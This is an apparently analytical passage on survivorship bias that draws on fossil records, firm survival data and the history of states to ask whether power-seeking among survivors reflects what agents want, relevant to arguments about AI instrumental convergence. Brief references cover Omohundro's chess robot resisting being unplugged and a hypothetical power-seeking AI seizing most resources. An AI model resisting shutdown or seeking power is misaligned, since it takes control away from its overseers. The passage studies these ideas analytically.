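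She also tested a claim by the sociologist Theda Skocpol, whose 1979 book on the French, Russian and Chinese revolutions held that foreign threats and defeats had contributed to virtually all revolutionary crises. Skocpol had compared her three cases with countries that had no revolution, but not on this point. Geddes took Latin American countries that had the kind of landowners and villages Skocpol's theory requires, and looked for cases in which one of them lost a war and was invaded or lost territory. Revolution followed within twenty years in one case, Bolivia, and did not follow in seven. Mexico and Nicaragua had revolutions without any such defeat. These countries were not a random sample either, but they at least allow an estimate of how often defeat led to revolution, the counterpart of a, which cannot be estimated from three successful revolutions alone.

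A study's end date can have a similar effect. The economist Albert Hirschman argued that inflation in Chile would come under control as rival groups learned that none of them gained by it. His figures ended in 1961, after inflation had fallen from 33% in 1959 to 5% in 1960 and then risen to 10%. Geddes extended the series to 1972 and found no sign that the groups had learned this. A list of today's most powerful firms has the same problem, because some of them may be heading for failures that would keep them off a later list.

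Geddes still wants political scientists to study striking cases, which she thinks are ideal for working out how something came about and for suggesting causes. A close study of one empire might show why its rulers wanted more land, but it can't show how many other rulers wanted the same and lost everything.

### Why the bold look wise

Missing failures can mislead even an observer who looks at every surviving firm. Denrell (2003), in *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management*, argues on theoretical grounds that risky practices may appear to improve performance among survivors even when they have no relation to performance among all the firms that ever existed. *Chance Explanations in the Management Sciences* restates the argument using firms whose performance varies randomly around an average and which survive only if they stay above some threshold. Among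 the survivors, firms with more variable performance will have done better on average, because the firms that had bad results are no longer there to observe.

Suppose cautious and bold firms both break even on average, but the standard deviation of their yearly profit is $1 million for cautious firms and $3 million for bold ones. Profits follow a bell curve, and any firm that loses more than $1 million closes. After a year, 16% of the cautious firms and 37% of the bold ones have closed. The remaining cautious firms made an average profit of $0.29 million, and the remaining bold ones made $1.8 million. A consultant who compared only the surviving firms would recommend boldness, even though it doesn't raise average profit.

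The effect is stronger at the very top. If we call a firm powerful when it makes more than $3 million, 15.9% of the bold firms qualify but only 0.13% of the cautious ones do, so a/b is about 118. The ratio of 100 in the worked case could therefore arise even if seeking power brings no advantage on average, as long as power-seekers take bigger risks. They might, for instance, borrow heavily to buy their rivals or go to war with a larger neighbour.

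Krakovsky (2004), in an article for Stanford's business school, reports that Denrell's idea came to him during a seminar on people who had founded several companies. The speaker described these founders as unusually persistent and good at winning support from sceptics. Denrell reflected that spectacular failures require the same qualities, since a bad project loses the most money when its founder won't give up and keeps persuading others to fund it.

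### Readers who know better

Lifchits and colleagues also tested whether people make allowance for hand-picked examples. The participants were Americans and others recruited online. One group saw founders of five companies, including Facebook and Uber, who had graduated from college. A second group saw founders of the same companies who had dropped out, and a third saw no examples. Participants then bet on whether an unnamed graduate or an unnamed dropout was more likely to build a company worth over a billion dollars. The analysis covered 1,317 people, and those who had seen examples had all confirmed that the experimenters chose those founders for being graduates or for being dropouts. Even so, 87% of those who saw graduates bet on the graduate, against 32% of those who saw dropouts and 47% of those who saw no examples.

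People can also fail to correct for selection when they have been told exactly where the data come from. In an investment game in *Everyday econometricians* (Barron, Huck and Jehiel, 2023), a project succeeds if three ten-sided dice add up to at least 22. An investor sees one of the dice, along with the results of past projects that other players chose to fund. If her die shows 8, the other two must total at least 14, which happens 28% of the time. But if earlier investors each saw one of those other dice and funded a project only when it showed 8 or more, then 60% of the funded projects that also had an 8 on her die will have succeeded. The players knew all the rules and could have corrected for this, but they relied heavily on the past results and invested too readily.

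The error disappeared when players could recognise in past projects the features that had persuaded earlier investors to fund them. Barron and colleagues also replaced one human in three with a computer that did not make the error. This made the error worse among the naive players, probably because the computer funded fewer bad projects and so left a record that looked even better.

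## Organisms: the fossil record, living species and evolution experiments

Many extinct species left fossils, so biologists can come closer than most researchers to counting the founders, including those with no surviving descendants. Hardly any organisms can plan, so biologists can also see how far selection alone can take a population towards power.

The best-documented trend in the fossil record concerns body size. Larger animals can often eat smaller ones or drive them away from food, so size is a rough measure of power, though some predators, such as wolves, can kill heavier animals, such as cows.

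### A 150-fold rise in the sea

Cope's rule, named after the nineteenth-century palaeontologist Edward Cope, holds that animal lineages tend to evolve towards larger size. Noel Heim, Jonathan Payne and colleagues tested it in *Cope's Rule in the Evolution of Marine Animals* (2015) on 17,208 genera, or groups of closely related species, from the past 542 million years. They worked out the animals' volumes from photographs and drawings, many of them in a 50-volume treatise on invertebrate fossils. According to Stanford News' *Animals tend to evolve toward larger sizes over time, Stanford study finds* (2015), the data covered nearly 75% of the marine genera in the fossil record.

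Average volume rose 150-fold over the period, so the average animal became a little over five times as long. Maximum volume rose more than 100,000-fold, while minimum volume fell by less than a factor of 10.

Such a rise could occur even if size were no help, because animals started small and there is a limit to how small they can get. Suppose that a lineage starts at the smallest possible size and at each step is equally likely to double or halve in size, except that at the minimum it stays the same size instead of halving. After 100 steps, the average lineage is 7.5 doublings above the minimum, or about 180 times its original size.

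To distinguish such drift from a real bias, the team simulated the animals' evolution. Each virtual species had some chance of producing a new species, staying as it was or going extinct, and a new species could be larger or smaller than its ancestor. *A driven trend toward larger size in the evolution of marine animals* (Heim, Knope and colleagues, 2014), an earlier report on the project, describes three versions. In the first, size drifted freely in both directions. In the second, it drifted above a fixed minimum. In the third, new species were more likely to be larger than their ancestors. Free drift should make the smallest animals shrink about as much as the largest grow, but the smallest hardly changed. A minimum would explain that, but Heim told Stanford News that drift did not explain well how far the average and maximum sizes had risen. The third version, with its bias toward larger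 species, fitted best.

However, most of the rise came from classes of animals that were already large early on and later split into more genera than the others, rather than from steady growth in all lineages. If we treat the classes as the members of the population, most of the increase belongs to the first term of Price's equation, which measures sorting.

The team suspected that the larger classes diversified more because larger animals can move faster, burrow deeper and catch larger prey, but Payne said they did not completely understand the reasons. Classes also differ in many ways besides size, any of which might have helped the larger ones diversify. Heim and colleagues also mention rising oxygen levels and richer food at the bottom of the food chain, which could have made large bodies possible without making larger animals better competitors.

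### Animals too small to leave a record

A different kind of survivorship affects even this data set, because tiny, soft animals seldom fossilise. *Endless forms most stupid, icky, and small* (Czekanski‐Moir and Rundell, 2020) argues that including them would have changed the conclusions. The drift models predicted that the smallest living animals could have a volume of about a millionth of a cubic millimetre. The smallest gastrotrich, a worm-like animal that lives between grains of sand, has a volume of about seven millionths. The model with a bias towards larger size predicted a minimum of about 100 millionths, but at least five major groups of animals include smaller species.

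This objection is strong for the lower end of the size range but weaker for the upper end, since adding gastrotrichs would not make the largest animals smaller. Its effect on the average size is hard to judge because nobody knows how many such animals lived in the earliest seas.

Most living animals are small, so anyone arguing that animals tend towards large size has to leave out most of them. The most abundant animals on Earth are probably either copepods, which are tiny crustaceans, or nematode worms. In one of the most thorough surveys of marine molluscs, the median adult was 8 mm long.

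Cope's rule also fits some groups much better than others. *Ecological determinants of Cope's rule and its inverse* lists studies that support it in dinosaurs, marine mammals and fossil mammals of North America, and others that found no trend toward larger size in island lizards, some freshwater fish and insects. *Turtle body size evolution is determined by lineage‐specific specializations* found no directional trend in turtles and describes such trends as rare among vertebrates, with mammals and pterosaurs as exceptions. Czekanski‐Moir and Rundell point out that even the baleen whales, which include the largest animal ever, drifted in size for 30 million years and became giants only in the last five million.

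### When size became a danger

Large land mammals have recently been more likely to die out than small ones. *Body size downgrading of mammals over the late Quaternary* (Smith, Elliott Smith and colleagues, 2018) compared the land mammals that died out with those that survived in four periods over the last 125,000 years. It added a fifth period, about 200 years from now, by assuming that every species now under threat will be gone by then. The extinct species were on average 100 to 1,000 times heavier than the survivors. This bias appeared on every continent and among both plant-eaters and meat-eaters, though it weakened in the last 10,000 years. In North America, the average mass of a land mammal species fell from 98 kg to 7.6 kg. If all the threatened species die out, the largest land mammal in a few centuries may be the domestic cow.

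The team then ran the same analysis on mammal fossils from the past 65 million years, in million-year intervals. Before humans and their relatives spread across the world, body mass was rarely linked to extinction. In one episode, about 29 million years ago, small species were more likely to go extinct. Changes in temperature did not make large species more vulnerable either. Smith and colleagues conclude that humans and their relatives were a main cause of the later extinctions of large mammals, because hunters tend to take large animals.

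This result doesn't contradict the increase among marine animals, since a group can produce new species faster without each of them lasting longer. But it means that an advantageous trait can become a disadvantage. An observer 125,000 years ago who listed the most imposing land mammals would have named mammoths and giant ground sloths, with no reason to expect that a much lighter primate would matter more. Geddes's warning about a study's end date applies to fossils too.

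Luck can also decide who survives. All living sea urchins and sand dollars descend from a few kinds that survived the worst known mass extinction, 252 million years ago. Czekanski‐Moir and Rundell think chance is as likely an explanation for their survival as better adaptation. If it was chance, the urchins are more like Borel's coin-tossers than Dutta and Radner's hoarding firms.

### Doing well by giving things up

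Many successful animals have less equipment than their ancestors had. Tapeworms have no gut. At least one species apparently lacks even clusters of nerve cells, whereas its free-living relatives have brains of 8,000 neurons or more. Barnacles manage with brains of fewer than 200. Clams, oysters and other bivalves almost certainly descend from animals with heads, and have lost them, yet there are 9,200 living species of bivalve. An oyster stays in one place and filters nearly seven litres of water an hour. (Bostrom's brain-digesting sea squirt is a less tidy example than it seems, because in one well-studied species the adult ends up with more neurons than the larva.)

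A tapeworm can do without a gut because it absorbs food its host has found and digested. It has not given up everything on Bostrom's list, because its hooks and suckers still keep it from being swept out of the intestine. A lineage that lasts must keep whatever it needs to survive and reproduce, but this may be very little, and it need not control anything else.

Free-living bacteria are harder to dismiss as a special case than parasites, which depend on a stronger animal. In 2005 Stephen Giovannoni and colleagues described the genome of *Pelagibacter ubique*, an open-ocean bacterium. It has about 1.3 million letters of DNA, against 4.6 million in the gut bacterium *E. coli*. Its group makes up roughly a quarter of the microbial cells in the sea. The usual explanation for its small size is that DNA requires nitrogen and phosphorus, which are scarce in the open ocean, and that a small cell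 has more surface for absorbing food relative to its contents. Many parasites with tiny populations probably lost genes by chance, but chance is a poor explanation in a population this large, because selection can act on very small advantages.

Some of these gene losses leave the bacteria dependent on their neighbours. *Prochlorococcus*, an extremely common photosynthetic bacterium, lacks the enzyme that most bacteria around it use to destroy hydrogen peroxide, which is poisonous to it. In 2012 Jeffrey Morris, Richard Lenski and Erik Zinser proposed that it could survive without the enzyme because other bacteria remove hydrogen peroxide from the water. *Prochlorococcus* became so common partly by losing control over its own defence.

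### Energy per second

If size is an unreliable measure, energy might be a better one. In *Contribution to the Energetics of Evolution* (1922), the American biophysicist Alfred Lotka argued that selection favours organisms that are better at capturing energy and using it to preserve their species. Where some energy is still untapped, a species that can tap it will multiply, and the total flow of energy through living things will rise. For example, he said, if farmers doubled the growth rate of their crops, they could grow two a year and feed twice as many people from the same land, without having more crops standing on it at any moment.

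Lotka qualified the claim in two ways. First, where the energy supply is fixed, the advantage goes to the organism that uses energy most economically. Second, selection can act only on the types that arise, as Alchian later argued for firms, so a law of selection is not by itself a law of evolution. Lotka thought suitable types would probably appear sooner or later, but admitted that this was partly a guess.

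The ecologist Howard Odum later developed Lotka's idea into the "maximum power principle". He used power in the physicist's sense of energy per unit of time, which is narrower than control over resources and others. A wheat field captures a lot of energy, but the farmer decides what happens to it. Hall and McWhirter (2023), in *Maximum power in evolution, ecology and economics*, report the criticism that Odum never really tested the principle and sometimes called a direct test extremely difficult, if not impossible.

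In 2008 John DeLong tried to test the principle using competition experiments, in which two species share a small laboratory ecosystem, and found that it predicted the outcomes. *Power, competition, and the nature of history* (2019), by palaeontologist Geerat Vermeij, cites this work as showing that winners gain or use more power than their rivals, or lose less.

The R* rule, a rival to the maximum power principle, also has impressive support from experiments, nearly all of them with microbes. It says that the winner is the species that can survive on the least of whatever is scarce. Ju and DeAngelis (2008) compare the two rules in *The R\* rule and energy flux in a plant-nutrient ecosystem*. Suppose two species share a tank in which fresh water replaces 20% of the contents every hour. Species A can grow by up to 100% an hour and reaches half that rate when there are 10 mg of food per litre.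 Species B can grow by only 50% an hour but reaches half its top rate at 1 mg. To replace the cells that wash out, A needs 2.5 mg per litre and B needs 0.67 mg. B therefore keeps multiplying until the food falls to 0.67 mg, when A grows by only 6% an hour and disappears. If the water instead replaces 45% of the tank each hour, A needs 8.2 mg and B needs 9 mg, so A wins.

The two rules can agree. If the incoming water holds 20 mg of food per litre, B's population eats 19.3 mg of it, whereas A's population, growing alone, would eat 17.5 mg. B wins because it can survive on less food, and its population also uses more energy. Where the rules conflict, Ju and DeAngelis report that simple models favour R*. So DeLong's result supports Lotka, but either a species that feeds quickly or one that survives on little food can produce it.

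### Rising power and surviving losers

Vermeij makes the broadest case that life as a whole has gained power. Early in his career he noticed that snail shells from the Pacific and Indian oceans were sturdier than those from the tropical Atlantic, and he came to see competition between predators and prey as a main driver of evolution. He argues that individuals or groups that win a contest for scarce resources usually spend more energy than the losers. Occasional innovations, such as warm blood or the complex cell, raise the limit on how much energy an organism can use. Winners also change their surroundings in ways that support more life, as burrowing clams do by bringing oxygen into the sediment. These gains persist and accumulate, so the total energy that ecosystems use has risen in steps. He describes "relentless selection in favor of increasing power" in UC Davis' *Geerat Vermeij Discusses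 New Book*.

Vermeij's claim is about total power, which a few powerful species can raise while most species stay weak and do perfectly well. Losers often survive with less power, in places where energy is scarce and competitors are few, and he writes that "reduced power among losers does not mean long-term vulnerability of lineages". Short-term winners may even endanger their own lineage. According to a UC Davis summary of an earlier book of his, large, dominant groups are more vulnerable to sudden disruption.

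Other ecologists doubt that power brings an inherent advantage. James Brown, Charles Hall and Richard Sibly proposed in 2018 that species with very different lives pass on about the same amount of energy to surviving offspring, per gram of parent, in each generation. A mouse produces young quickly for a short time and an elephant slowly for a long time, so their totals per gram are about equal. Vermeij, Grosberg and Roopnarine (2025), in *Energetics and evolutionary fitness*, reply that the disagreement depends on whether life is in a steady state or has expanded over its history. Life may be close to a steady state over short periods and still expand over long ones. If its energy use rose a thousandfold over 500 million years, the average increase would be only about 1.4% per million years, which no study of living animals could detect.

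### Twelve flasks

In all these cases biologists have to infer what the founders were like and what selected among them. Richard Lenski removed both uncertainties. In 1988 he started twelve populations of *E. coli* from a single strain, in flasks with a little glucose. Every day his laboratory moved 1% of each culture to a fresh flask, so the bacteria had to double six to seven times to recover their numbers. The researchers also froze a sample every 500 generations, so they can thaw an ancestor and make it compete with its descendants.

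After 50,000 generations the bacteria grew about 70% faster than the ancestor when the two competed. The cells became larger in all twelve populations. Filtering could not have produced these changes, because the founders were practically identical. Every improvement began as a new mutation that then spread.

All twelve populations also lost the ability to feed on the sugar ribose within the first 2,000 generations. Like the tapeworms, they lost something they did not need, since the flasks contained no ribose. The loss itself gave them a small advantage.

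The flasks also contained citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't take up when oxygen is present. It was the kind of untapped resource Lotka had in mind, but no population used it for about 31,000 generations. Then one population evolved the ability to do so, and its numbers rose several-fold. Zachary Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski thawed earlier samples from this population and let them evolve again. New citrate-eaters arose only from samples taken at generation 20,000 or later, so an earlier mutation must have made the step possible, or at least much more likely. The other eleven populations had the same food and the same daily pressure but did not evolve this ability in that time.

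Lenski's bacteria therefore show that selection can make organisms larger, faster-growing and better fed than their ancestors without any reasoning. They also show that a population can go thousands of generations without evolving a trait that would greatly benefit it.

### Why orangutans live alone

Yann LeCun has used the orangutan to argue the opposite of Omohundro's position. He wrote, in a public exchange reproduced in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, that "instrumental subgoals are much weaker drives of behavior than hardwired objectives", and asked how else one could explain why non-social animals such as orangutans do not try to dominate.

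The premise is only partly true. Full-grown male orangutans, with their wide cheek pads, make calls that carry through the forest. They fight one another and sometimes force females to mate. Orangutans lack the gangs and lasting alliances of chimpanzees, but the usual explanation is food. They are heavy and prefer ripe fruit, which grows on scattered trees, so several feeding together would soon strip a tree and have to travel further to the next. They spend more time together in the richer forests of Sumatra.

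An orangutan would gain very little by dominating others, because there is seldom another orangutan nearby to command and the food is too spread out to guard. Even one that reasoned perfectly might therefore live alone. LeCun's example would count against instrumental convergence if orangutans could gain a lot by dominating others, could see this, and still didn't try.

The case does support LeCun and Anthony Zador's weaker claim that intelligence by itself does not create an urge to dominate. Orangutans are clever but show less of this urge than chimpanzees do. But Omohundro's chess robot would resist being unplugged even if it had no such urge.

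An organism can adjust its behavior to what benefits it without reasoning. *E. coli*, the species in Lenski's evolution experiment, leaves its genes for digesting lactose almost switched off while it has glucose, and turns them on when the glucose runs out and lactose is present. A molecular switch does this, so the cell doesn't need to predict anything. If orangutans began to fight over fruit that someone had piled in a clearing, their behavior would depend on the benefits of domination, as a reasoner's would, but that alone would not show that they were reasoning.

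Fossils and competition experiments can show that a trait such as large size or the ability to feed on citrate has spread, and sometimes why. They can't show whether an orangutan that fights for a pile of fruit foresees what it will gain. Testing that requires changing what the animal knows while leaving the fruit where it is, and experimenters have made a similar change with birds that store food.

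## Firms: records of entry, growth and closure

Researchers can ask people starting a business what they want from it, which they cannot do with orangutans fighting over fruit. Governments also count nearly every new business that hires someone, including those that soon close, so the founders Alchian wanted to count are on record.

### How many last and how many grow

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics followed the private business establishments that opened in March 2013. An establishment is a single place of business, so a new branch of a coffee chain counts as one.

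| Years since opening | Still open | Closed during the latest year, as a share of those open at its start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.6% | 20.4% |
| 2 | 68.9% | 13.4% |
| 5 | 50.6% | 8.5% |
| 10 | 34.7% | 7.7% |

Survival rates are similar in other years. *Frequently Asked Questions About Small Business* (2026), from the US Small Business Administration's Office of Advocacy, gives average survival rates for 1994 to 2022 of 49.2% after five years, 33.9% after ten and 25.5% after fifteen. Sherwood News reports that 51.6% of the firms founded in March 2019, just before the pandemic, were still operating five years later.

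Even these figures leave out many founders, because the count starts when a business first has a paid employee, and 82% of American businesses have none. Only about 20% of start-ups last five years if we include those without employees.

The rate at which businesses close falls with age, from one in five in the first year to one in thirteen in the tenth. This may be because businesses get better at what they do, or because the weak ones close first. But the rate could fall without either, since Borel's coin-tossers also became safer the longer they played, even though every pair was identical.

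Surviving businesses also have more workers on average than the full group had at opening. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *18 percent of businesses opening in March 1994 remained open* (2018), 569,419 establishments opened in that month, with an average of 7.3 workers each. By March 2017, 102,360 remained, with an average of 22.7. Some of that increase is growth, and some may be because smaller establishments closed early. The survivors employed a little over half as many people as the whole group had at the start.

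Very few businesses become large. The United States has 21,041 businesses with 500 or more employees and 36.2 million smaller ones, so about one in 1,700 is large. Among businesses with employees, about one in 305 is. The Edge Malaysia reports that 4.7% of British businesses counted as "high growth" in 2023, meaning they had at least ten staff and had added 20% a year for three years.

Firms that end up large often start large. Brown, Earle and colleagues (2018), in *High-Growth Entrepreneurship*, studied every American firm with employees that started in a single year. The largest 5% provided more than half of the group's jobs at birth and more than two-thirds at age seven. A firm that started with at least 20 employees was about 40 times as likely to have at least 20 at age seven as a firm that started with one. Industry and the amount of finance explained little of the variation in size.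 Founders may have planned for different sizes.

### What founders want

*What Do Small Businesses Do?* (Hurst and Pugsley, 2011) used a survey that reached founders before their businesses were running. The survey's organisers screened 31,845 Americans in 2005, found 1,214 who were starting a business, and interviewed them in 2006 and again every year for four years.

Only 24% of the founders chose the statement "I want this new business to be as large as possible" over the alternative, a business small enough to run alone or with a handful of important staff. The median founder expected to have four employees after five years, and nine in ten expected no more than 29.

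If wanting the largest possible business is a rough sign of power-seeking, this survey comes close to measuring p, the share of founders who seek power. Of the 162 founders whose businesses still had revenue in 2010, 28% had said in 2006 that they wanted to be as large as possible, only four points above the share among all founders. With so few survivors, that gap could easily be chance, so it is weak evidence that the wish helped businesses last. A survey of the survivors alone would have given nearly the right share for all founders. However, surviving four years is a much weaker filter than becoming powerful, and few if any of the 1,214 founders are likely to have built a giant company.

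Founders could also give up to two reasons for starting. About half gave a reason other than money or a product, such as being their own boss, setting their own hours or enjoying the work. Some 41% had a good business idea or wanted to create a new product, and 34% wanted income. Being one's own boss mostly gives a person control over their own day. For example, someone who leaves a large employer to work alone as a plumber escapes other people's power without gaining much over anyone.

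The businesses behaved much as their founders had said they would. In a 2003 survey of American firms with fewer than 20 employees, 21% had added staff over three years, 66% had not changed and 13% had shrunk. That sample understates growth because it excludes firms that had grown to 20 or more employees. A second survey avoids this by following new firms of every size. Of the 2,617 that survived, 42% had added employees over the period studied, but only 11% had added more than five and 3.6% more than ten.

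This is direct evidence against the idea that people who set up organisations usually want them to grow without limit. It is weaker evidence about what they would do if growth were easy. A plumber may turn down a bigger business because it means managing staff, borrowing money and working weekends. Thorstad's Goal Realization could therefore hold for the plumber while Goal Pursuit fails because growth is too burdensome. That reason would not apply to an AI system that could expand with almost no burden.

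### Old companies die as often as young ones

Listed companies are much closer to the examples that writers on AI have in mind. *The mortality of companies* (Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues, 2015) examined 26,561 of them in North America between 1950 and 2009. It counted a company as born when it first reported sales in a financial database and as dead when it stopped. Leaving out companies that were still alive when the data ended would make lives look too short, so the study used statistical methods that count them as having lived at least that long. Half of any group of companies disappeared within roughly ten years, and the death rate hardly depended on age, so a company that had been listed for 40 years was about as likely to disappear in the next year as one listed for ten.

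A British study gives a similar figure over a longer period. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Corporate Darwinism* (2021) reports that 19 of 1,513 UK companies survived the seventy years after 1948. A constant death rate with a half-life of ten years would leave about 12, and one of eleven years would leave about 18.

A constant death rate is surprising if some companies are built to last and others aren't. Suppose that half of all companies have a 2% chance of dying each year and the other half an 18% chance. In the first year, 10% die. After twenty years, nearly all the fragile companies have died, and only 2.4% of the rest die each year. Daepp and colleagues found no such fall, so either listed companies don't differ much in durability, or they become more fragile with age, which roughly cancels the fall. The team describes a theory that old companies accumulate rules and fixed relationships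 and find it harder to change.

A listed company's age is weak evidence of how well it protects itself. If companies became safer by accumulating resources over decades, older ones should die less often, but older listed companies don't. The death rate of ordinary new businesses does fall with age, and one likely reason for the difference is that most weak companies fail before they reach the stock market. Daepp and colleagues do find that companies that were larger when they first appeared tended to live longer. They also find fewer deaths in the first few years after listing, perhaps because selling shares had brought in cash.

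Mergers and acquisitions caused 45% of the deaths, while bankruptcy and liquidation together caused only 8%. A company that another one buys hasn't necessarily failed, and its owners may have done very well out of the sale. Shareholders often agree to be bought out because the company's survival matters to them only as a means of making money. Dutta and Radner's profit-maximising owner, who would pay only so much to keep the firm alive, is therefore a better model of them than Omohundro's chess robot, which would not agree to be absorbed into a checkers machine even for a good price.

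The database records hardly any company deaths in its first 20 years, and every company already present in 1950 lasted at least 19 years. Companies did fail before the 1970s, so the early records evidently left out many of these failures. Daepp and colleagues repeated the analysis using only data from 1975 onwards and got similar half-lives.

The same constant death rate can't hold for every firm. At about 10% a year, about 4,500 of 100 million companies would reach a hundred years and none would reach two hundred. Yet the Japanese builder Kongo Gumi, reputedly founded in 578, lasted until 2006. A few firms must have had much better odds of survival or done something that kept their odds good, and a death rate averaged over thousands of companies doesn't show which.

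### Efficient, or just in demand

If Friedman's argument is right, markets should remove the least efficient firms. To test this, economists usually measure a firm's productivity by the value of its sales relative to the labour, materials and machines it uses. That measure depends on the firm's prices as well as its efficiency. Suppose two concrete plants use the same inputs. The first makes 100 truckloads and sells them at $900 each. The second makes only 90 but charges $1,100 each because it has no rival nearby. Measured by sales, the second plant looks 10% more productive, although it makes 10% less concrete.

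Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson (2008), in *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency*, separated physical efficiency from price by studying American factories whose products barely differ between producers, such as ready-mixed concrete, white bread, block ice and sugar. This let them measure each factory's physical output and work out the price it charged. Physically efficient factories tended to charge less, so revenue-based measures understated their efficiency.

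Both efficiency and strong demand helped a factory stay open, and demand mattered more. The market selected for profitability, which depends only partly on efficiency. An isolated concrete plant has a little power in this report's sense, because nearby builders have nowhere else to buy concrete. But its owner may not have sought that power, and may have inherited the site or seen a rival close. If survivors gained market power in these ways, they would have more of it than the factories that closed, but not because their owners wanted it.

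Other studies estimate how much of an industry's improvement comes from new producers replacing old ones. In 2001 Foster, Haltiwanger and C. J. Krizan divided productivity growth in American manufacturing between 1977 and 1987 into four parts.

| Source of the growth | Share |
|---|---|
| Surviving factories became more productive | 48% |
| Output moved towards surviving factories that were already more productive | −8% |
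| Surviving factories that improved also gained a larger share of output | 34% |
| New factories replaced ones that closed | 26% |

In terms of Price's equation, the first row is change within members. The last row, at 26%, combines the closure of poor factories with the opening of better ones, so filtering is only part of it. The third row mixes improvement and selection, and the split between the two depends on how that row is treated. A second method the three economists tried, which averages the starting and final years, has no such row and puts the share of improvement within factories at 65%. By either method, adaptation within factories contributed more than closure.

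In American retailing in the 1990s, by contrast, the same three economists found that nearly all of the growth in output per worker came from new shops displacing much less productive ones that closed. But many of the productive new shops belonged to national chains, whose managers studied a town, chose a site and built there. Much of what looks like replacement when we count shops is therefore adaptation when we count firms. A pattern of entry and closure can result from a good deal of planning, and whether it appears to show selection or foresight depends partly on the unit we count.

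These studies all measure productivity. A comparable split for power-seeking would require a record of which firms tried to dominate their markets, and the proportions might be quite different.

### Funds that vanished and companies that were great

The size of survivorship bias depends on how many members of a group disappear and how much they differed from those that remain. Researchers can measure it unusually precisely for mutual funds, which pool investors' money to buy shares. A fund that does badly often merges into a more successful one, and its poor record then drops out of lists of current funds.

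In 1996 Edwin Elton, Martin Gruber and Christopher Blake tracked all American stock funds above a minimum size that existed at the end of 1976, including those that later disappeared. When a fund merged, they used the terms of the merger to work out what its investors received. Looking only at surviving funds overstated returns by roughly 0.9 percentage points a year. As a simplified example, a bias of that size would arise if 30% of funds disappeared and had earned three percentage points a year less than the rest.

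This small annual difference compounds. An investment of $10,000 grows to about $67,300 after 20 years at 10% a year, but to about $57,100 at 9.1%. The difference can also reverse a conclusion. The average fund trails the market by a similarly small margin after fees, so a study of survivors may find that professional managers keep up with the market when they don't. Denrell's argument about risky practices also applies to fund managers, so the surviving funds that took the most risk may look the most skilful.

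Business books select firms far more narrowly. For *Good to Great* (2001), Jim Collins and his researchers began with 1,435 large American companies and chose 11. Each had ordinary or poor stock returns for fifteen years, then returned at least three times as much as the market over the next fifteen. The team compared the 11 with similar companies that had not made this improvement and reported what set the 11 apart, including modest but determined leaders and a focus on one simple idea.

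Collins included a comparison group, which most lists of great companies lack. But he chose the companies by their results, and chance can produce many good results among 1,435 companies. If no company was better than the others, and each one's shares beat or trailed the market at random with a standard deviation of 30% a year, about 65 would still do no better than the market for fifteen years and then triple its return over the next fifteen. Collins applied further tests, so luck alone could plausibly have produced the 11 companies he selected.

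The companies' later performance is a better test, because Collins could not have used it to choose them. In 2008 the electronics retailer Circuit City went bankrupt and the US government took control of the mortgage company Fannie Mae. In an article that year, Bruce Resnick and Timothy Smunt found that shares in only one of the 11 companies had continued to beat the market by Collins's own measure, and none had by a measure that adjusts for risk.

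Collins has replied that a company's later fall doesn't invalidate the lessons of its best years. That is a fair point, since an athlete's training may have worked even if she later stops. But it gives us no way to tell whether a practice caused the good years or just happened to accompany them. To find out whether management practices help firms, economists had to introduce them in some Indian textile factories, chosen at random, and not in others.

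### When a few firms employ most people

Counts of firms understate the economic importance of large ones. Almost all American businesses are small, but the 21,041 large ones employ 54% of private-sector workers, or about 3,500 people each. *The Age of Oregon's Private Business Establishments* (Grimoldby, 2026) shows a similar pattern for age. American establishments that opened before March 1993 are only 14% of the total, but they employ 38% of private-sector workers.

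Hurst and Pugsley accept part of this. Their discussant, the economist John Haltiwanger, stressed that even industries full of small firms contain many large ones. Retailing added jobs unusually fast between 2003 and 2005, and a relatively small number of firms created almost all of them. Someone who wants to know who employs Americans or lobbies their government is right to concentrate on large firms.

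The same applies to AI if the question is who will end up controlling most resources. Suppose companies release 1,000 AI systems, ten of them seek power, and one of those ten gains control of most of the resources that all 1,000 use. A power-seeking system then controls most of those resources, even though 99% of the systems never sought power. Large firms are relevant to that possibility if AI systems can grow at one another's expense, as firms do.

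But the argument from instrumental convergence is about what an agent is likely to want, given almost any goal. Someone deciding whether to switch on one new system needs to know what share of the 1,000 systems seek power. Weighting each system by what it eventually controls would raise that share from 1% to nearly 100%. The closest comparison among firms is with the 1,214 people who were just starting out, about three-quarters of whom wanted a business they could manage themselves or with a few employees.

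## States: which ones died, which lasted and why

Political scientists have mapped hundreds of states and dated their disappearance, but nobody surveyed the founders about how large they wanted their states to become. Political scientists also have a theory that competition makes states look after themselves, whatever their rulers want, and writers on AI have borrowed it.

### Nobody to call

The political scientist Kenneth Waltz set out the theory in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). A shopkeeper can call the police if a rival burns down the shop, but a government whose neighbour invades has no higher authority to call. Waltz calls this lack of a ruler over states anarchy. Since any state may use force, each has to see to its own survival.

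Earlier writers often explained conflict by human nature. Waltz, in *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory* (1988), recalls that Hans Morgenthau traced conflict to "the desire for power", which he often treated as more basic than the circumstances in which people struggle for it. That desire resembles the inherited urge described earlier. In Waltz's theory, by contrast, rulers with very different temperaments can behave alike because they face the same situation.

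Waltz compares states to firms in a market, since they too can disappear or copy more successful rivals. After Prussia defeated Austria in 1866 and France in 1871, for instance, other continental governments copied the Prussian general staff. In Price's equation, disappearance belongs to the first term and copying to the second. Waltz doesn't work out how much each contributes.

Waltz assumes only that states want at least to survive, whether their other aims are to conquer the world or to be left alone. A state that gathers a lot of power alarms others, who arm themselves or form alliances against it, so Waltz expects a sensible government to seek enough power to be safe. John Mearsheimer, in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001), replies that no government can know how much is enough, so a great power does best to dominate its region if it can. On Waltz's version, the evidence from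 states supports a modest form of Thorstad's Goal Pursuit but not his catastrophic form.

### War and the tax collector

The sociologist Charles Tilly described European history as a competition of this kind, in which "war made the state, and the state made war". *War Did Make States* (Cederman, Galano Toro and colleagues, 2023) presents his argument as two feedback loops. As armies grew larger and more expensive, rulers needed more taxes and soldiers, and officials to raise them. Rulers who managed this won territory, which helped to pay for the next war. Those who lost had less to fight with and became easier targets.

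Tilly estimated that Europe had about 200 political units in 1500 and 25 in 1918. If no new states had formed, half of the remaining units would have disappeared about every 140 years, while half of listed companies disappear about every ten. New states did form, so the true death rate was higher.

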